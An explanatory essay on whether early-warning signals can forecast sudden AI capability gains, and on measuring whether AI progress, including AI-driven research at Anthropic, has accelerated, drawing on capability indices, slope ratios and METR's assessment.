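An alternative is to train on real transitions, where many of the same kind exist. Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2025) did this in *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment*, using r/place, a Reddit event in which millions of people coloured the pixels of a shared canvas. Groups drew pictures and defended them, and rivals sometimes replaced a picture within minutes. The researchers trained a program on thousands of pictures from 2022, using measures such as the number of active users and how quickly defenders repaired damage.

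The program caught half of the replacements that were less than 20 minutes away, with a false-alarm rate of 3.7 per cent, and still worked on the 2023 event. It did better than all the general indicators the researchers tried. Recovery slowed before some replacements but sped up before others, so a rule based only on slowing would have missed part of the pattern.

Most of these methods show that a change may be coming, but not when. Masuda's *Predicting Tipping Points in Complex Systems* describes a newer network method that estimates the date, but it needs 20 measurements from every part of the system.

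### Changes that give no warning

Critical slowing down comes before a tipping point only if the valley flattens gradually. Many sudden changes happen in other ways.

| Cause | Example | What the indicators do |
|---|---|---|
| A large shock | A huge fire destroys a healthy forest | Nothing beforehand |
| Conditions that change too fast | Pressure on an ecosystem grows faster than it can adjust | Stay level or fall slightly |
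| Chance | A run of bad years wipes out a stable population | No steady rise, though stronger noise can raise the variance |
| A valley that narrows as it disappears | Some populations that need a minimum number of animals to breed | Both fall, because recovery speeds up |
| Slowing down in something nobody measures | Some model food webs | Nothing in the measured quantity |

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cover the first four cases. The last comes from *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013), which found that even simple model ecosystems can collapse without showing the usual warning signals. Whether a signal appears depends on which quantity an observer measures, and observers often learn enough about the system to choose the right one only after it has collapsed.

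The indicators can also rise when no tipping point is near. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals without tipping. Switching to a noisier sensor can also produce a false signal, because it increases the measured variance.

### When one tipping point sets off another

A system that tips can push others towards their own tipping points. In *What do we mean, 'tipping cascade'?* (2021), Klose and colleagues distinguished three patterns in two coupled systems. Suppose a lake receives 7 units of fertiliser and turns murky at 10, and a second lake upstream is about to turn murky.

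In a two-phase cascade, the upstream lake turns and sends down 2 extra units. The lower lake then receives 9 and stays clear until its own supply rises further. In a domino cascade, the upstream lake sends down 4 extra units, which brings the lower lake to 11, and it turns without any other outside change. In a joint cascade, both lakes turn so close together that nobody can tell which turned first.

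The two cases differ in how much warning they give. In the two-phase case, the lower lake spends some time near its threshold, so its recovery can slow noticeably and people have time to act. In the domino case, it goes from 7 to 11 with little time in between. Klose and colleagues found that the usual indicators then fail to warn of the second change, and that the cascade is hard to stop once it has begun. An observer would have to watch the upstream lake and know how strongly the two lakes are connected.

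Wunderling and colleagues (2021) applied a similar model to the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation and the Amazon rainforest. Meltwater from Greenland, for example, can weaken the Atlantic circulation. Some links reduce the risk of tipping, as when a weaker circulation cools Greenland and helps preserve its ice. The thresholds and the strengths of the links are uncertain, so the researchers ran the model many times with different values.

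Overall, the links made the four systems less stable under global warming. The ice sheets often started the cascades, and the Atlantic circulation often passed them on. Unlike the points in Watts's network, each system also responds to an outside pressure, so warming can bring several of them close to their thresholds at once. The model is very simplified and calculates the states the systems eventually settle into, so it doesn't predict when they would tip.

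### Which AI systems meet the conditions

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares the sudden arrival of AI capabilities to water freezing at a certain temperature. Even if the comparison is apt, it doesn't show that recovery slows before the sudden change. For the indicators to work, a system must stay near a resting state, the pressure on it must change slowly, and someone must measure it many times before it tips.

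Progress at the frontier of AI meets none of these conditions. Developers keep improving their models, so scores have no resting state to return to, and compute grows quickly. If a benchmark record changes four times a year, filling a window of 50 measurements takes more than twelve years. Models also come out at irregular intervals, which Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025), in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, regard as a serious obstacle for the standard methods. A new training technique may act like a large shock, and replacing a saturated benchmark changes the measuring instrument. Greater scatter in scores would therefore be poor evidence of an approaching jump.

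Some capability cascades would probably show no slowing down. When several capabilities lack only the same prerequisite, their scores can stay at zero until it arrives, as with the agent that could not check its own work, so nobody can measure how quickly they recover from a disturbance. The arrival of the prerequisite resembles the push from the upstream lake. Slowing down is more plausible when gains multiply and k rises gradually towards 1.

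A single training run comes closer to the conditions these indicators require. A skill can stay on a plateau for thousands of steps, and developers can measure it at each one. But they usually lower the learning rate during training, which makes each update smaller and so reduces the noise. Variance could therefore fall even as a jump approached, and autocorrelation could rise just because the model was changing less between measurements.

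A large population of running agents may be the closest match in AI to an ecosystem or climate system, because its usual behaviour can persist for a long time and an operator can record it continuously. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which populations of language-model agents formed shared conventions that a committed minority could overturn. But this kind of tipping changes what agents do together, and may not involve any new capability.

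### Direct tests on neural networks and agents

Critical slowing down occurs in language models. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) examined text generated by partly trained models at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is, and tracked how the chance of a proper noun changed with position in the text. In an untrained model, the chance settled quickly, at the same level whatever the temperature. By training step 128, that level had begun to depend on the temperature, and with further training the chance also took longer to settle at intermediate temperatures. The model's transition began at around step 100, so the slowing down came with the change and gave no advance warning.

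Researchers have made the most attempts at early warning for grokking, the late jump from memorising examples to solving new ones. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks an internal measure that is low when a few patterns dominate a network. In ten training runs, this measure's distance from a critical level explained about half the variation in the time left before grokking. The paper describes this relationship as consistent with critical slowing down and reports an average warning of about 12,000 training steps.

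This is weaker evidence than it appears. The curve describes the level of the measure, not how quickly the network recovers from a disturbance. It was fitted only to runs that grokked, so it gives no false-alarm rate, which is the selection problem Boettiger and Hastings described. The warning also begins when the forecast first comes within 20 per cent of the true time, a moment nobody could identify during a live run.

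Two other studies show how much the missing cases matter. Both measure how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), this measure jumped before grokking in 11 of 13 runs. In the slowest runs, the jump came only 2.6 per cent of the way to grokking, so it was early but little help in predicting when grokking would occur. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) compared tasks that led to grokking with tasks that didn't. The size of the jump distinguished the two groups only in hindsight, and combining it with other geometric signals did not produce a usable forecast.

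Grokking may not be the kind of change that should give this warning. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes it to chance. In this account, the network sits in a valley that still has high sides when the randomness of training throws it out. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) argues that such escapes give no warning in general, however abrupt they are.

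Chance also seems to matter in language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds, from ten training runs at each of several model sizes, that some capabilities appear sharply and at random times. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, argues that a capability appears when the last missing parts of a circuit happen to line up. In one of Dong's experiments, models that went too long without practising a skill could no longer learn it, but their loss on new text kept falling smoothly, so the loss alone would not have revealed the threshold. Dong could still estimate when a capability arrived from a precursor, with a median error of 5 per cent on six new models. Knowing the parts of a circuit was more useful here than a general sign of instability.

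Signs of disorder can also appear too late to warn of a transition. In the small model studied in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), errors became more frequent and more varied during a transition. The paper suggests that similar disorder might warn of later capabilities, but does not test this.

For populations of agents, the closest attempt is *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers simulated a community of 25 language-model agents that had to share work and resources to survive, and used instructions to change the agents' values. The population quickly collapsed when all the agents lacked benevolence. When the researchers varied the share of such agents, the outcome changed abruptly at around 25 per cent. They tried only five shares, from 0 to 100 per cent, so the change may be more gradual than it looks.

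Zhang and colleagues show that a group of agents can have something like a tipping point, with the mix of values as the outside pressure. But they mostly compared separate communities with different fixed mixes. A test for early warning signs would involve slowly changing the mix within one community and checking whether its recovery from disturbances slowed before it collapsed.

None of these studies shows that rising variance or autocorrelation can forecast a new AI capability. Developers could test this fairly because they can repeat small training runs, whereas climate scientists can't rerun the Earth's climate. The test would need many runs in which the model gains the capability and many in which it cannot, as in Howe's experiments, with the window and the alarm level fixed beforehand. Developers could also measure recovery directly by briefly training a model on unusual text and counting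 the steps until its earlier performance returns. An operator of running agents could add a few that behave differently, remove them, and time how long their influence lasts.

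## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up

If gains keep making further gains possible in many areas, AI systems should begin to improve faster overall, even if nobody has identified the capabilities involved. Outsiders can look for this speed-up in published test scores, without access to a model's training. The evidence is indirect, because a bigger budget or a better training method would also speed up progress, and a short cascade might end without changing the overall pace.

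A single benchmark can't show a lasting change in the pace of AI progress, because it soon saturates. Researchers also can't compare a rise from 40 to 60 per cent on one benchmark with a rise from 10 to 30 per cent on its harder replacement. They therefore combine many benchmarks into a capability index, which estimates a single score for each model from its results on tests of differing difficulty.

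### Building a capability index

The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. It places the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar idea to AI models and whole benchmarks. They assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

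where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 per cent, two units above scores 88 per cent, and one unit below scores 27 per cent.

The formula allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose three models have these results, and α is 1 for both tests.

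| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | Not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | Not tested | 50% |

If the easy test has a difficulty of 0, the old model is at 1 and the middle model is at 2. The middle model scored 27 per cent on the hard test, so that test is one unit above the middle model, at 3. The new model scored 50 per cent on the hard test, so it is also at 3, two units above the old model.

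Real scores never fit together this neatly, so Ho and colleagues adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

The formula does not determine where zero lies or how large a unit is. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

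The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the index's scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also reports a correlation of 0.93 between the index and Arena ratings, which come from people choosing between two models' answers. That correlation is reassuring because the two measures use different evidence, although any two measures that rise as models improve will tend to agree.

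One number can't describe a model fully. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81 per cent of the variation on average. An index can therefore describe general progress fairly well, but a cascade through ten capabilities and a uniform improvement in all ten could produce the same number.

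### The slope ratio

An analyst can measure a change of pace with a slope ratio, which is the recent rate of increase in a capability index divided by the earlier rate. A ratio of 1 means the pace has stayed the same, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled. The analyst's choice of when the recent period begins can affect the ratio more than the scores do.

Suppose a developer's best models have these scores.

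| Month of release | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 100 | 106 | 112 | 118 | 124 | 132 |

The score rises by one point a month until month 24, then by eight points in two months. Splitting the record at the second-to-last model and measuring between end points gives a recent rate of (132 − 124)/2, or four points a month, and a slope ratio of 4. Splitting one model earlier gives a recent rate of (132 − 118)/8, or 1.75 points a month, and a ratio of 1.75. Splitting at month 12 gives a ratio of 1.43.

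The release date also affects the result. If the developer had held back the last model until month 30, the split at month 24 would give a ratio of 1.33 for the same model. Measurement errors change the ratio most when the recent period is short. An error of two points in the final score could move the ratio of 4 to between 3 and 5, but would move the ratio of 1.75 only to between 1.5 and 2.

Analysts usually fit lines through all the points instead of joining the end points, and a computer can choose where to split the data for the best fit. Ho and colleagues tested this method on artificial scores, so they knew whether progress had accelerated. With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it wrongly reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14 to 54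 per cent, depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommended using the method to decide what to investigate further.

Applied to real models, the method placed a break in April 2024. The best models improved by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 units a year after it, a ratio of 1.95. This was just below the threshold of 2 that the researchers had set for reporting an acceleration.

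### Claude Mythos Preview and the models since

In April 2026, Anthropic began reporting a slope ratio for its own models. Its version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores differ from Epoch's. The trend includes only models that set a new company record.

For Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models marked the split. With the split at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the split at Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months before announcing Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. As in the invented example, the range is wide because one high score came soon after the previous one.

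Anthropic checked the result by removing groups of related benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it first appeared. To estimate the error bars, it repeated the fit 100 times with a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks. An upward bend remained after these changes, but its size varied considerably. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty.

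Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, and near the top of the logistic curve a small difference in score implies a large difference in capability. If α is 1, a rise from 95 to 98 per cent corresponds to almost a full unit of capability, compared with about an eighth of a unit for a rise from 50 to 53 per cent. A few wrongly marked questions can therefore greatly change the best model's estimated capability. Very hard benchmarks are also a problem because nearly every model scores close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues suspected that their method overestimated the difficulty of such benchmarks, which could make the first model to do well on them look more capable than it is.

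Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. A straight line through the scores of the company's earlier record-setting models rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above this line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above the line, close enough to count as a return to the old trend. Opus 4.7 did not enter the slope ratio because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so set no record. Anyone following only the ratio would have missed this evidence that not all of Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster.

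In September 2026 Anthropic published the following scores, all from the same fit.

| Model | Released | Score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 159.5 | 156.3 to 165.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 160.7 | 157.4 to 167.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 |

The score rose by 2.5 points in the twelve weeks from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, or about 11 points a year. That is close to the old rate and far below both faster rates from April. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was probably "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward".

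This is the most natural reading, but the scores are also consistent with a moderately faster trend. Twelve weeks of progress would add about 3 points at the old rate and about 6 at double that rate, while each interval in the table spans at least 9 points. Because the models share many benchmarks, some errors will affect all of their scores equally, so the differences between models are probably more accurate than the individual scores.

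Later releases have not settled whether progress has sped up. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, to be level with Mythos 5.1 or slightly ahead of it in AI research. Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on that model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes Anthropic's view that AI has not dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research, citing METR's estimate of a speedup of about 1.9 times. A steady index would be consistent with that estimate if further progress is also becoming harder.

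### Reasoning models and time horizons

Anthropic's trend describes a single company. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines models from several developers using four measures of progress: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate.

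Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a definite date. Epoch AI then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, added one more observation, and repeated the process.

On the general, long-task and mathematics tests, a pair of straight lines predicted best. One line covered reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the other covered earlier models. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as earlier models. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for any particular forecast.

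Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted the results best. Models on this test get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

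This exception matters in looking for a cascade because the three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily reward correct ones. If the ability to reason at length had brought many other capabilities within reach, we would also expect faster progress on tasks that developers had not trained for. The results so far fit a powerful training method applied to selected subjects at least as well as they fit a wide cascade. Developers also gave models more compute for answering at about the same time, so we can't credit the speed-up to reasoning alone.

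The change is most dramatic in METR's time horizons. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures, measuring a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) therefore treats the method as another application of item response theory. An hour of human work is easier to understand than a point on an index, but an index can include benchmarks even if nobody has timed people on them.

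Over the longer record, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Ho and colleagues cite a possible change in 2024 to a doubling time of four months, and by spring 2026 the measurements since 2024 suggested about three months. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 with a seven-month doubling time, 8 with a four-month doubling time and 16 with a three-month doubling time.

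The index and the horizon agree more closely than they appear to on their graphs. When Ho and colleagues matched their capability scores to the logarithm of the horizon, the scores explained 85 per cent of the variation in models they had set aside for checking. A year's progress of 0.55 units corresponded to a horizon 7.6 times as long, or a doubling about every four months. A steady rise in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, measured in hours.

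### Units, choice of tests and one-off jumps

Capability has no natural unit, so it is unclear whether the time horizon or an index describes progress better. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it. On an index, the same step looks unremarkable. The essay compares this to the study of heat before thermodynamics gave temperature a firm meaning.

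Part of this objection does not apply to the slope ratio. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which fits a similar index to 782 models, notes that its scale "has an arbitrary origin and unit", but both cancel when we divide one slope by another. The ratio does change if we stretch one part of the scale more than another. For example, if four models equally spaced in time have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, the slope ratio is 1 on a logarithmic scale, because every step is one doubling. In hours, with the split at the third model, the horizon rises by an average of 1.5 per interval before the split and by 4 after it, a ratio of about 2.7.

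A bend in the trend is more convincing if it appears on more than one reasonable scale. The 2024 change partly meets this standard. Ho and colleagues found that progress on their index became 1.95 times as fast, and a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four is a speed-up of 1.75 times. But the two scales are closely related, so the evidence would be stronger if a measure with a different basis also showed the change.

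The choice of benchmarks can also make an index show a much stronger speed-up than there is in the work most people do. Researchers tend to keep benchmarks on which models are visibly improving, and developers train for the abilities those benchmarks measure. Anthropic acknowledged that relying on the benchmarks it normally tracks has this kind of selection effect.

The way an index combines results can make this worse. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that Epoch's index uses scores for whole benchmarks, not answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. If a company added twenty coding tests just as its models improved at coding, the index could start rising faster even if the pace of progress elsewhere was unchanged.

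Analysts can reduce this risk by fixing the set of benchmarks before a new model arrives and calculating a separate trend for each subject. They also need tests that allow them to compare old and new models. *The Price of Intelligence* accepted only benchmarks that covered both periods and could still distinguish between recent models, and ten qualified. A trend over several years may therefore depend on a few of these tests, even if the full index contains many more.

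Finally, analysts may mistake a single jump for a new trend. Suppose the developer in the invented example returns to its old pace after month 26, scoring 138 at month 32 and 144 at month 38. With the split still at month 24, the slope ratio falls from 4 to 1.75 and then to 1.43. The ratio will stay above 1 for years, although only one release beat the old pace.

The later models' distance from the old trend line is more informative than the slope ratio alone. After a single jump, they stay about the same distance above the line, whereas with a faster trend each new model is further above it. In the invented example, the last three models are all six points above the old line. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was about as far above the old line as its other recent Mythos models, which also suggests a single jump.

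Past technologies offer some guide to how often such jumps occur. In a 2020 survey, AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends, such as ship size and explosive power. It measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate of progress. Ten events each brought more than a century of progress at once, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. AI Impacts had looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably less common across all technologies.

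By the same measure, Mythos Preview was a jump of about five months. That is much smaller than the jumps in the survey, though five months of AI progress can include important new capabilities. The survey is less useful for identifying lasting changes of pace. For that, an analyst needs several models released after the change, preferably from more than one developer.

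## Working out whether AI is causing its own speed-up

The possible cascade that forecasters watch most closely is one in which AI gets better at AI research and so helps produce more capable AI. The first public sign of it might be a capability index that starts to rise faster, but the index measures the pace of progress, not its cause. To find the cause, an analyst has to estimate how fast models would have improved if nobody had used AI to develop them. The gap between that pace and the actual one is the AI-attributable acceleration.

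### Other ways to bend the curve

AI companies have been adding compute, staff and money for years. Steady growth in all three can produce steady progress, so if progress speeds up, either at least one of them has begun to grow faster or something new is contributing.

Growing revenue is a plausible cause of a speed-up, because a company that earns more can buy more compute and improve its models faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covers. Better models also attract more customers, so this is a feedback loop too, but it runs through sales and would work even if people did all the research.

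One unusually large model can also raise the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Claude Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than the Opus series. If its compute was above Anthropic's usual trend, later models might return to a slower pace. The essay adds that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would exaggerate the jump.

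New ideas, such as the reasoning models that Epoch AI linked to faster progress, can have the same effect without any AI doing research.

These causes overlap with AI's contribution. Suppose a researcher thinks of a way to train models 20 per cent faster on the same chips, and an AI agent writes the code in a day. If the researcher would otherwise have needed a week to write it, AI brought the gain forward by six days. If the company would never have spared anyone to write the code, AI made the whole gain possible. The company's records would look the same in both cases.

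### A growth model with compute held fixed

A separate question is whether AI research could keep speeding itself up without more hardware. Economists' models of research give a simple way to think about it. Let A be the quality of AI software, defined so that when A doubles, the same hardware can do twice as much research work. Let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

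where c is a constant, λ is the return to effort and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, because some researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for the same computers. If β is 0.5, each doubling of quality cuts the growth from a given effort by about 29 per cent, because the easy improvements are gone.

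While people do the research, R depends mainly on hiring. Once AI does all of it, R rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of quality now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year.

| β | Growth rate after each doubling | Time for ten doublings | Growth rate after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
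| 0.5 | 1.07 times as fast | 7.5 years | Twice the original |
| 0.6 | Unchanged | 10 years | Same as the original |
| 0.7 | 0.93 times as fast | 13.9 years | Half the original |

A small difference in β therefore determines whether progress speeds up or fades out, much as a small difference in k does for neutrons in a reactor. With β at 0.5, quality in the equation becomes infinite after about 15 years, so the equation must stop applying before then.

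Current estimates of λ are too rough to settle the question. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts this exponent on labour at about 0.55 in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. That range is twice as wide as the gap between the top and bottom rows of the table, and β is uncertain too. The estimate is also for making each researcher faster. Running more copies of an AI researcher would probably help less, since ten people rarely finish a project ten times as fast as one.

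The model also treats λ as constant, but a shortage of compute for experiments could lower it. If research output is the square root of the product of labour and compute (a simple case of what economists call a Cobb–Douglas function), adding labour can raise output without limit. If output is instead the harmonic mean of the two, the amount of compute limits how far extra labour can raise it.

| Labour, with compute unchanged | Output under the square-root formula | Output under the harmonic mean |
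|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 times | 1.33 times |
| 10 times | 3.16 times | 1.82 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |

The formulas differ by only 6 per cent when labour doubles, so it is hard to distinguish them using data from a period of modest change. At a hundredfold increase, one gives five times as much output as the other. Redwood Research thinks the real relationship is closer to Cobb–Douglas, at least for increases below about thirtyfold. In METR's *Notes* in July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper on the same problem and asked whether feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence for such a loop as limited and lists compute among the things that could dampen it.

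AI can speed up research even if β is larger than λ. A one-off improvement in AI tools that doubled research effort would raise the growth rate by half, but this increase would fade as ideas became harder to find. An observer during the fast period could correctly say that AI had caused an acceleration, but would be wrong to expect the acceleration to reinforce itself.

### The fourfold gain of April 2026

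When Anthropic reported a bend in its index in April 2026, it argued that AI had not caused it. Technical staff had said in a survey that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic held that this amounted to less than a doubling of overall progress, and that a doubling would require a gain "roughly an order of magnitude larger". Anthropic also noted that staff had used earlier, weaker models while developing Mythos Preview, so if AI had caused the bend, those models would have been responsible.

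Redwood Research agreed that a fourfold gain in productivity could speed up progress by less than fourfold, but disputed how much less. It took "four times as productive" to mean that AI helps staff as much as doing everything, from thinking to meetings, four times as fast would. With the same compute for experiments, algorithms would then improve 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Redwood attributes roughly two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, whose growth would not speed up. Overall progress would therefore be 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast as before.

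The same formula shows how much depends on the exponent.

| Exponent on labour | Overall progress if staff are 4 times as fast | Staff speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.76 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.09 times | 3.7 times |

Fortyfold is an order of magnitude above fourfold, and none of these exponents requires that much. Anthropic may have used a different model, and Redwood asked the company to publish it or let outsiders review it privately.

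Redwood did not believe the fourfold figure. Its own guess was a speed-up of about 1.55 times, which the formula converts to about 1.18 times the earlier pace of progress. Staff may have meant something else when they answered the survey. A researcher might need four weeks to repeat this week's work without AI, but without AI they would have chosen different work. For example, they might use AI to produce 20 charts in an afternoon, when they would otherwise have drawn only the two that mattered. Staff might also have been thinking of AI as extra colleagues, and having four times as many people is less useful than having one team work four times as fast.

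Redwood also thought Anthropic's timing argument was a reason for more concern, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger model should cause a larger one. The argument makes sense as an explanation of which model caused the bend, but it offers little reassurance about what would happen next.

### Why productivity is hard to measure

Anthropic had previously relied on a staff survey in its February risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

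A randomised experiment should give a better answer, because it compares similar tasks with and without AI. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that experienced programmers took about 20 per cent longer when they could use AI tools. It began another in August 2025, but by February 2026 it no longer trusted the results. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more and more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The people who gained most from AI were therefore probably missing, which would make its benefit look too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

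Companies can count code more easily than they can run an experiment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI, but says this "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain. One reason is that programming is only part of research. If programming took up a third of a researcher's time and AI made it eight times as fast, the researcher's work as a whole would take 71 per cent as long, a 1.4-fold speed-up.

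That calculation assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work. When code is easier to produce, new experiments also become worth trying, so the true benefit could be higher. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual Anthropic researcher achieves.

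### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the cause is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises its methods and figures. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the benchmark data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves or to Anthropic's internal systems.

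METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence for this speed-up is Anthropic's capability index.

| Estimate from the index | Rate of progress since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
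|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent interval around it | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95 per cent interval covers errors in the data but not errors in how METR analysed them. The range of results from other analysis choices is more informative here, because its lower end would mean almost no acceleration. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

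METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, one of the most obvious alternative explanations, did not cause the acceleration. More compute for experiments, faster hiring and new ideas could still have contributed. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but said this was very uncertain. It also thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025.

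If the pace is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (80 per cent of 0.9 is 0.72). If the true pace is 1.4 times the old rate, the same share gives about 1.3. These estimates are rough because 1.9 is an average over a year, whereas the 80 per cent describes the end of that year, when AI was probably doing more.

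People can work much faster with an assistant that cannot do the job alone, so the conclusion does not mean that AI was running Anthropic's research. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life".

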